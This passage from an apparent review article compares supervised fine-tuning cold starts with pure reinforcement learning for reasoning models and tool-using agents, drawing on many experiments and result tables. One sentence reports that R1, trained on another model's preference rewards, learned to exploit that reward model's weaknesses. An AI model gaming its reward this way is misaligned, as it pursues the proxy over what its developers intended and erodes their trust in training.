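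The formula describes the best possible policy, but in real training the model learns only from the answers it samples. R1-Zero went through its questions 1.6 times with 16 answers each time, or about 26 attempts per question. If the base model solved a question once in a thousand attempts, the chance of at least one success would be about 2.5%. RL can still learn to solve such questions if practice on easier ones makes success on the harder ones more likely, but it can't get started if the model fails at every question.

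Qu tested this with an artificial task on five-digit numbers. One operation moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds three to the first digit, keeping only the last digit of the sum. Applied in that order, they turn 48213 into 82134 and then into 12134. Qu used SFT to teach three small models each operation separately, until they could do both almost perfectly. The models then had to carry out sequences of two to four operations that included both. Before seeing any examples of such sequences, none of the models solved any of 150 test problems in 64 attempts each.

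Qu fine-tuned some copies of the model on 100 or 300 examples of mixed sequences, then ran the same GRPO training on every copy. The table shows pass@1 before and after RL, with the results after RL averaged over three runs.

| SFT examples of mixed sequences | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% → 0% | 0% → 47.6% | 0% → 0% |
| 100 | 6.4% → 45.2% | 54.8% → 97.9% | 4.6% → 31.1% |
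| 300 | 75.1% → 98.8% | 96.0% → 98.9% | 19.2% → 86.8% |

Without the examples, the two Qwen models learned nothing from RL, even though they had every skill the task required. After SFT on a hundred examples, they sometimes succeeded, and RL then made those successes much more common. This is the clearest case for SFT before RL, because the examples supplied complete solutions that the models otherwise never produced, whereas form-only examples supply just the format.

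Gemma seems to be an exception because it improved, but its training logs show that before RL it had already solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts. Those few successes in 128,000 attempts were apparently enough for RL to build on. A score of zero on a test set therefore doesn't prove that pure RL will fail. Developers should measure success on the problems they plan to use for RL, with many attempts at each.

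The experiment also shows that RL can do more than make common answers more reliable. With 100 examples, RL raised the share of problems that Qwen3 solved at least once in 64 attempts from 18% to 48%. Tang and colleagues argue that RL can't invent a concept that is missing from pretraining. Qu's results are compatible with that claim, because the models already knew the individual operations and RL taught them to combine them more reliably. Natural mathematics problems are harder to divide into known skills, so it is uncertain how well the result applies to them.

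Coverage helps to explain why direct RL in *RL Excursions* did well on GSM8K but fell behind on MATH. The pretraining checkpoints could already solve some school problems but failed on many competition problems. A checkpoint's pass@k before RL also predicted its pass@k afterwards well. Sampling more answers per problem didn't make up for poor coverage. Bansal and colleagues compared groups of 5 and 64 answers on easy and hard school problems, and both reached similar final scores. For the same amount of computation, groups of 5 often did better, especially on the hard problems, apparently because training could cover more of them.

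Pure RL also needs a reliable way to recognise success. A program can check the answer to a mathematics problem or run tests on code, but it can't judge an essay this way. Guo and colleagues found that when the reward came from another model's preferences, longer training could lead R1 to exploit that model's weaknesses. They used such rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final RL stage, and relied on supervised examples for tasks without a reliable check.

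## Agents and tool use: when expert trajectories help and when they confine

Pure RL needs a model that sometimes succeeds, and an agent is less likely to succeed by luck than a model that only writes an answer. An agent might send a query to a search engine or change a booking in a database, read the reply, and decide what to do next. A task can take dozens of these tool calls, and the reward usually comes only at the end. Expert trajectories can show an agent how to complete such a task, but they can't cover every reply a website or customer might give.

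### Why agents struggle to start with RL alone

A tool call must follow an exact format, or the program that runs the tool can't read it. *AdaReasoner* (Song, Sun and colleagues, 2026) trained models to use image tools with a reward that drops to zero if any step of an attempt has a format error. Suppose an agent makes 20 calls per task under this rule and gets the format right 90% of the time. About 12% of its attempts will have no format errors. If one in ten of those reaches the right answer, 9% of GRPO groups of eight attempts will contain a success. Raising format accuracy to 99%, with no improvement at the task itself, would increase that to 49%.

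Either a cold start or the reward can teach a model the format of tool calls. Song and colleagues give partial credit for choosing a real tool and filling in its arguments correctly, even when the final answer is wrong. The model can then learn to make proper calls before it has solved any problem.

The environment's replies cause a different problem, because a demonstration contains only the web pages that the expert's queries returned. If the student words a query differently, it gets other pages that no demonstration covers. Errors can therefore compound faster than in ordinary text generation, because both the student's own words and the environment's replies can lead it away from situations the expert faced.

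### What a cold start adds

In *ACLArena*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics, web-style search, online customer service and instruction following. They ran RL directly for mathematics and instruction following, which the base model could already attempt. For search and customer service, they began with SFT on successful trajectories, because the base model hadn't learned to make structured tool calls. When they skipped SFT for search, the share of correctly formatted outputs fell during RL, and more outputs hit the length limit.

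*InfoAgent* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) measured how SFT before RL affects final accuracy. The researchers built search questions from linked Wikipedia entries and replaced names and dates with vague descriptions, so that one simple search wouldn't find the answer. OpenAI's o3 model supplied 14,000 expert trajectories. The researchers then ran RL on Qwen3-14B with and without first doing SFT on these trajectories. BrowseComp tests the ability to find obscure facts online, BrowseComp-ZH is its Chinese counterpart, and Xbench-DeepSearch is another Chinese search test.

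| Test | Accuracy, RL only | Accuracy, SFT then RL | Tool calls, RL only | Tool calls, SFT then RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 3.0% | 10.0% | 9.7 | 33.5 |
| BrowseComp-ZH | 15.8% | 18.7% | 8.2 | 20.4 |
| Xbench-DeepSearch | 33.3% | 35.3% | 6.8 | 16.5 |

SFT more than doubled the number of tool calls on every test, but it made a large difference to accuracy only on BrowseComp, where the model without SFT almost never succeeded. That model also repeated queries more often. During RL it had learned to search more, but not to try something different when a search failed.

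The comparison may favour SFT because the researchers chose RL questions that the SFT model answered correctly in a quarter to three quarters of its attempts. If the model without SFT was trained on the same questions, many were probably too hard for it to learn from. A fairer test would use questions of suitable difficulty for each starting model.

RL still produced most of the gain in the main InfoAgent model, which scored higher than the one in this comparison. Its BrowseComp accuracy rose from 1.0% to 4.7% after SFT and then to 15.3% after RL. WebSailor-72B, an earlier search agent about five times as large, scored 12.0%.

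### Known procedures and open-ended tasks

Song and colleagues compared the two recipes on tasks with and without a clear best procedure. In VSP, a model must find a safe path across a frozen lake with holes, or check whether a given path is safe. In Jigsaw, it must choose the piece that completes a picture. In GUIChat and WebMMU, it must answer questions about screenshots of web pages. For each task, the researchers designed a sequence of tool calls by hand and had a language model write the reasoning between calls. The table shows scores for the 3-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-VL.

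| Task | 3B, RL only | 3B, SFT then RL | 7B, RL only | 7B, SFT then RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VSP | 35.1 | 94.7 | 73.2 | 97.6 |
| Jigsaw | 43.0 | 94.8 | 72.3 | 96.6 |
| GUIChat | 89.6 | 85.5 | 92.5 | 88.6 |
| WebMMU | 58.9 | 63.5 | 73.0 | 68.2 |

In the path-checking part of VSP, the demonstrations taught the model to mark the starting point, draw the proposed path on the image, and look for places where the line crosses a hole. The 7B model checked 99.2% of paths correctly when SFT came before RL, but only 55.2% with RL alone, barely better than guessing between "safe" and "unsafe". Because a guess is right about half the time, RL alone produced frequent rewards, but they mostly reflected luck and did little to reinforce the drawing procedure.

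On the web-page tasks, the SFT cold start lowered the 7B model's scores by four to five points. Song and colleagues argue that nobody knows the best way to use tools on such varied questions, so teaching a fixed procedure keeps RL from finding better ones. The 3B model's results only partly fit this explanation, because SFT helped it on WebMMU. A weaker model may gain more from learning an imperfect procedure than it loses by exploring less.

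Poor demonstrations could also explain the drop. To write the web-page examples, the researchers gave a language model the correct answer and its position on the screen, then asked for tool calls that would lead there. An agent that doesn't know the answer has to search for the right place, and these examples may not show how. SFT had already lowered the 7B model's WebMMU score from 59.1 to 51.6 before RL began.

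A cold start doesn't always prevent RL from finding a better method. None of the VSP demonstrations used A*, a standard shortest-path algorithm. When the researchers made it available as a tool during RL, the 7B model learned to call it more than once per path-finding problem. Accuracy on those problems reached 96.3%, compared with 44.8% when the tool was unavailable. The model also learned to stop calling A* for path-checking, where it didn't help. Here, one call to A* replaced most of the planning, so its benefit was easy for RL to detect.

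### Gains that did not carry over to new tasks

Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Corrected Actions*, found a case where SFT raised the reward during RL but did not help on new tasks. They used the airline and retail tasks of τ²-Bench, a newer version of the customer-service test τ-bench. The agent was Nvidia's small Nemotron 3 Nano 4B model, and the expert was Google's Gemma 4 31B.

Before RL, the untuned model completed 47.8% of held-out tasks. SFT on the expert's trajectories raised this to 53.3%. The researchers then ran 300 steps of GRPO on both models. The SFT model earned more reward on the training tasks, but its held-out score fell back to the level of the run without SFT.

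SFT and RL used the same tasks. Zeng and colleagues suspect that SFT taught the model patterns specific to those tasks, and that RL then strengthened them. They didn't test this explanation, and the result comes from a single small model. By contrast, over-training Qwen3-8B on customer service lowered its score on retail tasks, the kind it had trained on, but not on airline tasks.

A third run started from a model trained with the paper's own method, Critique-Augmented Agentic Fine-Tuning (CAFT). The student attempts each task itself, and the expert reviews every step. When the student makes a mistake, it learns to write the expert's explanation of what went wrong, then the correct action. This model completed 60.3% of held-out tasks before RL, and during RL it stayed about five points ahead of the other two.

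In CAFT, only the expert could see the reference solution. The student still completed 57.7% of tasks before RL, more than the model trained on the expert's trajectories. This suggests that expert help is more useful when it addresses situations the student gets into.

Imitation failed more clearly on WebShop, a simulated online store where the agent must buy a product that meets a customer's request. The expert succeeded 53.1% of the time, but the three students trained on its trajectories succeeded 15.0% to 19.1% of the time, down from 24.3% to 43.1% before SFT. In the failed attempts the researchers describe, the students kept searching until they ran out of turns and never bought anything. Zeng and colleagues suggest the students had learned how the expert explored but not when it stopped.

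RL might have corrected this. If every request were equally hard, a 15% success rate would mean that 73% of groups of eight attempts included at least one that ended in a suitable purchase, and RL would reward those attempts. But Zeng and colleagues ran RL only on customer service, so their WebShop result shows that imitation can damage an agent, though not whether the damage would survive RL.

A cold start can also harm skills the model already has. Wang, Wang and colleagues trained one model on their four subjects in turn. When training moved from search to customer service, the model's accuracy on the 2026 AIME problems fell from 23.3% to 6.0%, and its score on a set of search questions fell from 45.2 to 14.6.

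To find out which part of training had changed the model, the researchers had each checkpoint predict the next token in AIME solutions written by the mathematics-trained model, at positions where that model had been uncertain. Before customer-service training, the checkpoint and the mathematics model had the same top choice 73.8% of the time. SFT lowered this to 67.2%, and the RL that followed left it unchanged. SFT therefore caused nearly all of the change, although the changed predictions weren't necessarily worse.

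### What the trajectories contain

The choice of examples can decide whether a cold start helps. In *ASTER*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) studied a model that solves mathematics problems by running Python code. They wanted to avoid interaction collapse, their term for when a model does nearly all its reasoning in text and uses code only for a trivial check at the end.

Researchers ran RL on Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 without SFT and after SFT on each of three datasets. Two of the datasets came from earlier projects, and most of their trajectories had only one or two tool calls. SFT before RL beat RL alone only with the third dataset, which the researchers had built themselves and which had many more long trajectories. Rewarding only correct answers that involved a tool was no substitute for SFT on this data, because tool use rose at first but often shrank back to simple checks.

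The researchers then divided their data by the number of tool calls, ran SFT on each part, and followed each with the same RL. The update counts in the table are based on the assumption that every run used the paper's standard six epochs and batches of 128.

| Trajectories used for SFT | Number of trajectories | SFT updates | Rank on AIME 2025 after RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 9 tool calls | 4,000 | about 190 | 1 |
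| All | 45,000 | about 2,100 | 2 |
| At most 5 tool calls | 37,000 | about 1,700 | 3 |
| At most 1 tool call | 22,000 | about 1,000 | 4 |

The model trained on the smallest dataset performed best and kept the highest entropy during RL. It also received the least SFT, which could have helped preserve its plasticity. But the amount of SFT can't explain the rest of the ranking, because the model with the most SFT updates came second and the one trained on trajectories with at most one tool call came last. The longest trajectories may also come from harder problems, so the number of calls may not be the only cause.

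SFT on the 4,000 long trajectories lowered the final ASTER model's AIME 2025 score from 72.7% to 54.6%, and RL then raised it to 85.0%. A developer who judged the cold start by accuracy before RL would have rejected it.

Long trajectories also helped InfoAgent before any RL. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned one model on trajectories with fewer than ten tool calls and another on trajectories with ten or more. The long trajectories raised BrowseComp accuracy from 2.8% to 7.1%, but the model trained on them ran out of space for text on 80% of the questions, compared with 5% for the model trained on short ones. The researchers recommend adding a small share of short trajectories so that the agent also learns to finish.

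More trajectories from a good expert won't necessarily make an agent more flexible. *VideoZoomer* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to answer questions about long videos. The model first receives 64 frames and can then request up to four close-ups of particular moments. After SFT on successful trajectories by GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, it often requested at most one close-up and then answered, whether or not the clip had helped. It had copied the experts' most common pattern, and successful trajectories rarely show what to do when that pattern fails.

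The researchers therefore collected the model's own wrong attempts and asked an expert to find each mistake and continue correctly. Adding these corrected attempts to the original examples brought the set to about 11,000 trajectories, and they ran SFT again before RL.

Song and colleagues tested similar examples, which showed the agent noticing a mistake and going back. When the agent had no A* tool, these examples raised its path-finding accuracy after RL from 44.8% to 84.3%. But they also seem to have made the model more dependent on the tools it knew. When the researchers introduced A* only at test time, 17% of the calls to it worked for the model trained on these examples, compared with 95% for the model trained without them.

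Agents can also depend too much on the names of their tools. In another experiment, Song and colleagues used only Jigsaw examples for the cold start, then ran RL on Jigsaw, VSP and web-page questions. At test time, they changed the tools' names and descriptions.

| Training of the 7B model | VSP | Jigsaw |
|---|---|---|
| RL only | 30.7 | 66.1 |
| Ordinary SFT, then RL | 28.0 | 59.2 |
| SFT with random tool names, then RL | 47.3 | 90.6 |
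| Random tool names in both SFT and RL | 78.9 | 83.5 |

The ordinary cold start did worse than RL alone on both tasks. Giving the tools random names and reworded descriptions forced the model to read what each tool did, and the cold start then helped even on VSP, which its examples didn't cover. Ordinary SFT therefore confines the model partly through details that a developer can easily vary.

### Which features of a task decide

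Whether an agent needs a cold start depends largely on why the untuned model fails. Reading a few dozen of its attempts, before collecting any demonstrations, can show which of these cases applies:

| What the untuned model does | What it lacks | A sensible first choice |
|---|---|---|
| Makes calls that the tools can't read | The format | A short cold start, or partial reward for correct calls |
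| Makes valid calls but gives up early or repeats itself | Persistence and alternatives | SFT on long trajectories, including recoveries from mistakes |
| Earns rewards only by guessing | A reliable procedure | SFT on that procedure, if someone knows one |
| Succeeds sometimes, in different ways | Consistency | RL without SFT, with a cold start as a comparison |

Whether expert trajectories help can depend on the model. On WebMMU, the same demonstrations helped the 3B model and hurt the 7B one, so a cold start that an older model needed may limit its successor.

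Whether expert trajectories help also depends on how many tool calls the agent can make once deployed. Zhang, He and colleagues ran RL twice from the same cold start, with a limit of 10 calls per problem in one run and 50 in the other. When they allowed only two calls at test time, the 10-call model scored 51.5% and the 50-call model 32.3%. With up to 256 calls, the models scored 77.7% and 83.0% respectively. Long demonstrations are thus a poor fit for an agent that must answer after one or two searches, and RL, like SFT, can teach the wrong habits.

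Comparisons between starting points for RL should use tasks that appear in neither SFT nor RL, and should include some new tools if the agent will have to use new tools in practice. In Zeng and colleagues' experiment, the model that had copied the expert earned a higher reward in training but had no advantage on held-out tasks.

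## Ways of imitating that leave the model able to learn

When a model needs demonstrations, a developer can change how it learns from them. The developer can use a loss that pushes the model less hard toward the expert's exact words, or rewrite the demonstrations to be closer to what the model would write itself. The developer can also have a teacher continue partial answers that the model wrote. Many of these methods raise scores after SFT, but a model that will go on to RL should be judged by its score after RL, and several of the papers report no such score.

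### Changing how hard each token pulls

Cross-entropy raises the logit of an expert token with probability $p$ by $1-p$ and lowers each rival's logit by the rival's own probability. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, keep this form but replace the model's probabilities $p_i$ with a sharpened version:

$$q_i = \frac{p_i^{1/\beta}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/\beta}}$$

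The method, Game-theoretic Entropy Maximization (GEM), raises the expert token's logit by $1-q_y$ and lowers each other token's logit by $q_i$. Setting $\beta$ to 1 gives ordinary cross-entropy. At 0.7, the value used in the main experiments, GEM lowers the most likely alternatives more than cross-entropy does, and rare tokens less. Its updates also shrink sooner once the expert token is the most likely one. *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes these updates as sparse and targeted.

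Suppose 90% of the solutions to a problem use factoring and 10% complete the square. Training with cross-entropy settles at those proportions, while training with GEM settles at about 82% and 18%. If the data contain only one solution, though, GEM keeps pushing its probability toward 100%. GEM then slows the narrowing but doesn't limit how far it goes.

After three epochs of fine-tuning on general instructions, Llama-3.1-8B had an entropy of 0.76 with GEM and 0.42 with cross-entropy. On HumanEval, GEM raised pass@100 from 75.5% to 82.5% and did not change single-attempt accuracy. Li, Chen and colleagues expected the extra variety to help RL but left testing this for future work.

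GEM treats every position alike, including those where only one token is right. Chen, Liu and Meng (2026), in *SED-SFT*, encourage variety only where the model has a real choice. Their loss for each token is

$$\ell = -\log p + M\left(p-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2$$

Here $M$ is 1 if the model's two most likely tokens have a low combined probability, and 0 otherwise. In the main setting, the extra term applies to roughly the 30% of positions where the model is least certain.

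The combined loss is still lowest at $p=1$, although the extra term alone would move $p$ toward 0.5, as the paper describes. The gradient of the combined loss pushes up the expert token's logit with strength $(1-p)^2(1+2p)$, which shrinks much faster than $1-p$ as the model grows confident. So SED-SFT, like GEM, still pushes the model toward certainty, but less strongly.

Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT) changes the pull in the opposite way. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, start from the view of SFT as RL with a reward of one divided by the probability of the expert's text. To cancel that inflated reward, they multiply each token's loss by its probability:

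$$\ell_{\text{DFT}} = -\,\mathrm{sg}(p)\,\log p$$

The symbol $\mathrm{sg}$ means that training treats this factor as a constant. Suppose an expert token has a probability of 0.1 and its only rival has 0.9. Cross-entropy gives the expert token a loss of 2.30, and one update with a step size of one raises its logit by 0.9 and its probability to 0.40. DFT gives it a loss of 0.23, and the same step raises its logit by 0.09 and its probability to only 0.12. If the expert token starts at 0.9, both methods move it to about 0.92.

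The table compares how strongly each loss pushes on the expert token's logit. The GEM column assumes one rival token, and the SED-SFT column applies only at the positions that method selects.

| Probability of the expert's token | Cross-entropy | GEM | SED-SFT | DFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.09 |

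### Why DFT can sharpen a model

DFT limits large changes in the model toward unfamiliar text, which can help a great deal before RL. When Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 100,000 math solutions, its average score on five benchmarks rose from 21.3 to 23.6 with ordinary SFT and to 37.2 with DFT.

But DFT hardly eases off on tokens that the model already prefers, and it barely teaches the ones it considers unlikely. If route $j$ appears in the data with frequency $q_j$ and the model gives it probability $p_j$, DFT's average push on its logit is

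$$p_j\left(q_j - \sum_i q_i\,p_i\right)$$

This is the formula for RL's average push, with each route's frequency in place of its reward. If 60% of the solutions use factoring and 40% complete the square, DFT keeps favouring factoring until the other method disappears, even though both are correct. So DFT loses some of the protection that varied data normally give.

Wu and colleagues saw a related pattern when they measured token probabilities on the training set. Ordinary SFT mostly raised low probabilities, while DFT raised some probabilities and lowered others, leaving more tokens with very high or very low probabilities. The tokens with the lowest probabilities were mostly function words and punctuation.

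DFT is also a poor way to teach facts, because a fact the model doesn't know starts with a low probability. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions from real users, ordinary SFT raised accuracy from 31.2% to 36.6%, while DFT lowered it to 30.1%.

### A softened target, and tokens to skip

In *Learning While Staying Curious*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) found that adding an entropy reward to the SFT loss, the obvious way to preserve variety, was hard to control. A small reward barely changed entropy, a large one pushed some predictions toward random choice, and values in between didn't reliably improve results. Maximising entropy pulls every prediction toward a uniform distribution over the whole vocabulary, a flaw it shares with label smoothing.

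Their method, CurioSFT, instead pulls the model toward a softened copy of itself:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \pi_\theta(y_t) + \frac{\alpha}{2}\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t)}{\pi_{\text{copy}}(y_t;\hat{\tau})}\right)^2$$

The copy follows the model slowly during training, and $\hat{\tau}$ is the temperature that softens its predictions. At 1.5, the highest temperature CurioSFT allows, routes with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 become 0.44, 0.32 and 0.24. Their order stays the same, and a token to which the model assigns a very low probability remains far less likely than a plausible one.

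CurioSFT chooses the temperature separately for each position by setting a target for how much entropy should rise. With the paper's settings, the target rise is about 0.04 nats where the model is certain and 0.42 nats where its entropy is 2 nats. The model's predictions of facts and numbers therefore change little, while more alternatives remain plausible at words such as "wait" and "alternatively", which often begin a new line of reasoning. The extra calculations lengthened each training step from 43 to 54 seconds.

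Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-KL Divergence-based Token Masking*, go further and leave some of the expert's tokens out of imitation altogether. Their method, EKSFT, skips the positions where the model's entropy is highest and those where its predictions have moved farthest from the starting model's. The loss has three terms, with weights $\lambda_H$ and $\lambda_{\text{KL}}$ on the last two:

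$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{kept}} - \lambda_H\, H_{\text{skipped}} + \lambda_{\text{KL}}\, \mathrm{KL}_{\text{skipped}}$$

The first term is the ordinary SFT loss, averaged over the remaining positions. Of the other two, one rewards entropy at the skipped positions and one penalises KL divergence from the starting model at those positions. These two terms matter because training on the rest of the text also changes the model's predictions at the skipped positions.

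Skipping tokens without adding the two extra terms gave mixed results. Before RL, Qwen3-4B averaged 39.4% on four mathematics competitions, compared with 41.0% after ordinary SFT, while Qwen3-8B averaged 41.3%, compared with 39.1%. With the extra terms, EKSFT beat ordinary SFT on both models.

EKSFT aims to use a small dataset to bring out skills the model already has. It seems less suitable for teaching a new method, because the expert's choice of method often occurs at the kind of uncertain position that EKSFT skips.

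### Whether the gains last through RL

Three of these papers compare several kinds of SFT by following each with the same RL. The table gives average scores on mathematics tests after RL. The tests differ between columns, so scores are comparable only within a column. PSFT is an existing method that limits how far each update can move the model.

| SFT before RL | *SED-SFT*, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | *SED-SFT*, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | CurioSFT paper, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | EKSFT paper, Qwen3-4B | EKSFT paper, Qwen3-8B |
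|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 47.3 | 43.4 | 46.6 |
| Cross-entropy | 56.00 | 35.65 | 53.7 | 45.8 | 48.3 |
| GEM | 55.46 | 32.66 | 56.2 | – | – |
| DFT | 55.36 | 30.95 | 54.4 | 39.1 | 39.9 |
| PSFT | – | – | 56.8 | 45.9 | 47.8 |
| The paper's own method | 57.20 | 37.71 | 58.7 | 47.4 | 51.1 |

DFT gave the clearest result. In *SED-SFT*, its scores before RL were by far the best, at 54.2 for Qwen against 43.3 with cross-entropy, but after RL it scored lower than cross-entropy on both models. In the EKSFT experiments, DFT followed by RL scored lower even than RL without SFT. The Llama model's answers were more alike after DFT than after any other loss. These results are what we would expect if DFT raises accuracy by sharpening the model, although DFT had a small advantage after RL in the CurioSFT experiments.

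SED-SFT's gains over cross-entropy, 1.20 points for Qwen and 2.06 for Llama, look less certain. Before RL, SED-SFT was slightly behind cross-entropy on both models, so the gains appeared during RL. But the Llama gain depended on two settings, the share of positions left alone and the number of top tokens used to select them. Of the six combinations Chen, Liu and Meng tried, two scored more than a point above cross-entropy, two were within 0.1 points of it, and two were below it. They chose the best combination using the same benchmarks they report, so its lead probably includes some luck.

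CurioSFT's gain of 5.0 points is the largest, but it gained only 2.3 points on Qwen3-4B-Base and 2.0 on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The 5.0-point gain also shrinks to 1.9 when CurioSFT is compared with PSFT instead of ordinary SFT. On its two models, EKSFT gained 1.6 and 2.8 points over ordinary SFT, and 1.5 and 2.0 over the best competing method. Its effect on pass@32 after RL was larger, at 5.6 points for both models, which suggests that it preserved useful alternatives.

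Extra entropy doesn't explain these rankings well. In the CurioSFT experiments, GEM left the model with an entropy of 0.66 and PSFT with 0.32, yet PSFT led to the better result after RL. Ordinary SFT also raised entropy, from 0.15 in the base model to 0.31, and this may be because the examples, long solutions from DeepSeek-R1, taught the model alternatives it rarely used before.

The strongest reason for doubt is that the same method does well in one paper and badly in another. GEM finished 2.5 points above cross-entropy in the CurioSFT experiments and 3.0 points below it on *SED-SFT*'s Llama model. In every column, the method that the paper proposes scores highest. Researchers may tune their own method more carefully than the ones they compare it with, and software bugs have weakened the ordinary SFT baseline in some published comparisons. The tests are also small. AIME has 30 problems a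 year, so a model that reliably solves one more of them gains 3.3 points on that test.

None of the three main comparisons includes the alternatives that take the least compute, which are stopping ordinary SFT when the variety of answers peaks or averaging the over-trained weights with the base model's, as in Rejuvenation. A gain of one to three points over a fixed SFT recipe could therefore disappear if the baseline were a well-chosen checkpoint. The experiments give good reason to avoid DFT before RL, but not to expect a reliable gain from any of the other losses.

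### Demonstrations closer to the student's own writing

A developer can also keep the ordinary loss and change the text that the model imitates. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026) noticed in *How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?* that training on a strong teacher's solutions could make a student model worse at programming. They suspected that much of the training went into learning the teacher's style.

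Their method, TESSY, has both models write each solution together:

1. The student writes up to 20 tokens, typically starting with a phrase such as "Okay, let's see".
2. A small classifier finds where the connecting phrases end and the problem-solving begins, and discards everything after that point.
3. The teacher continues from there, and another classifier cuts its text where the problem-solving ends.
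4. The two models alternate until the reasoning is complete, and the student then writes the final answer.

The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B as the teacher and Qwen3-8B, which had already learned to reason, as the student. They fine-tuned the student on 80,000 programming solutions for up to nine epochs and tested it on two sets of contest problems.

| Source of the solutions | LiveCodeBench-Pro | OJBench |
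|---|---|---|
| No further training | 25.4 | 18.8 |
| Student, best of five attempts | 26.1 | 18.3 |
| Teacher | 22.1 | 8.7 |
| Teacher and student together | 36.7 | 25.4 |

Training the student on its own solutions did little harm but taught it little. Training it on the combined solutions taught it much more, even though the teacher had written 78% of their tokens. The student wrote the rest, including connecting words such as "wait" and "but", the same kind of words that CurioSFT constrains less.

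Style may not be the only cause. The combined solutions were also shorter, and with a limit of 40,000 tokens they solved more OJBench problems than the teacher did alone. With a limit of 64,000 tokens, the teacher solved slightly more. A student that copies the teacher's longer reasoning may reach the token limit before it answers.

Huang and colleagues do not report any RL after this training. Their result is also less relevant to a developer starting from a base model. When the student was Qwen3-8B-Base, the teacher's solutions no longer did harm, and the combined solutions led by 7.1 points on LiveCodeBench-Pro but only 0.4 on OJBench.

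Trajectory-mixed supervision (TMS) gets its demonstrations from the student's own training history. Khan and colleagues first run ordinary SFT and save ten checkpoints along the way. Each checkpoint answers every training problem once. They then return to the original model and train it on a mixture of the reference solution $y^*$ and the checkpoints' answers $\hat{y}^{(t)}$:

$$q_\alpha = \alpha\,\delta_{y^*} + \frac{1-\alpha}{10}\sum_{t=1}^{10}\delta_{\hat{y}^{(t)}}$$

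Each $\delta$ stands for one fixed answer, and $\alpha$ is 0.25, so the reference solution makes up a quarter of the training targets. The rest are close to what the student might write and include several approaches to the same problem. TMS doesn't check whether the checkpoints' answers are correct.

On the MATH problems, TMS reached a pass@100 of 74.0%, about the same as GRPO, compared with 66.0% for ordinary SFT. TMS also caused far less forgetting than SFT. Before training, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct scored 66.9 on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. It scored 42.3 after ordinary SFT, 65.4 after TMS and 66.7 after GRPO.

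Closeness to the student can't fully explain this. Training the model on its own original answers should have changed it very little, but it still lowered the ARC-Challenge score to 51.4. Using only the final checkpoint's answers lowered it to 48.3. Mixing answers from different stages seems to matter, but Khan and colleagues don't show why. They also don't test whether a model trained with TMS gains more from later RL, though its high pass@100 makes that plausible. TMS requires training the model twice and generating ten answers per problem.

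### A teacher for the student's own partial answers

TESSY and TMS finish their datasets before the final round of training begins, so the text gradually becomes off-policy as the student changes. On-policy distillation avoids this by having the student write new answers throughout training. At each token, a teacher gives its own probabilities for what should come next, and the student learns to match them:

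$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{OPD}} = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi_S}\left[D\big(\pi_T(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi_S(\cdot\mid s)\big)\right]$$

Here $\pi_S$ is the student, $\pi_T$ is the teacher, and $D$ is a measure of distance such as KL divergence. The state $s$ is the problem plus everything the student has written so far. Like RL, this method trains the student on situations it gets into itself, including its own mistakes. Unlike RL, it gives feedback on every token, even if the final answer is wrong. The teacher's probabilities can also show several good continuations, whereas a written solution shows only one. Comparing probabilities is difficult if the two models divide text into different tokens. TESSY avoids this problem by exchanging text.

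In *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens*, Nie (2026) argues that researchers focus too much on the loss and too little on where the partial answers in training come from. To test this, he trained Qwen3-0.6B-Base on GSM8K in several ways and measured forgetting with TruthfulQA and MMLU. He trained one model with deliberately harsh SFT, using five epochs and a high learning rate, and then used it as a teacher.

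| Training | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.8% | 30.0% | 43.6% |
| Mild SFT | 51.2% | 29.5% | 44.4% |
| Harsh SFT | 42.0% | 24.5% | 36.4% |
| On-policy distillation from the mild SFT model | 51.2% | 29.0% | 43.4% |
| On-policy distillation from the harsh SFT model | 46.6% | 27.5% | 43.0% |
| RL | 47.2% | 29.0% | 44.2% |

The student of the harshly trained model beat its teacher on all three tests. Nie explains that a damaged teacher may still give useful guidance on a partial answer it would not have written itself. In this version, the teacher wrote short continuations of the student's text, and the student learned them with ordinary cross-entropy. A version that matched only the teacher's next-token probabilities fell to 4.0% on GSM8K, so training on the student's own text doesn't always work.

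The result is less surprising than it sounds, because the untrained model was already better than the harshly trained teacher. On-policy distillation raised the untrained model's GSM8K score by 1.8 points and slightly lowered its scores on the other tests. The harsh SFT run also used unusually aggressive settings, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of where the partial answers came from. Mild SFT did at least as well as on-policy distillation on every test, so this experiment gives developers who can train more gently no reason to switch to on-policy distillation.

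Nie didn't run RL after distillation, but others have. In *OPD Before RL*, the distilled version of Qwen2.5-3B gained more from RL than the SFT version did. Zeng and colleagues' customer-service agent, trained on critiques of its own attempts, kept its lead through RL. It matched the best held-out score of the run that began without SFT after only about 60 of the 300 RL steps. Both experiments used small models, and neither separates the effect of training on the student's own text from the effect of the teacher's more detailed feedback.

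*RL Starts before RL* (2026) compared several forms of distillation on twenty benchmarks and found that, as with SFT checkpoints, the model that was stronger before RL didn't always do better after it. Neither accuracy nor pass@k before RL fully explained the differences.

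## Mixing expert solutions into RL, and the faulty comparisons

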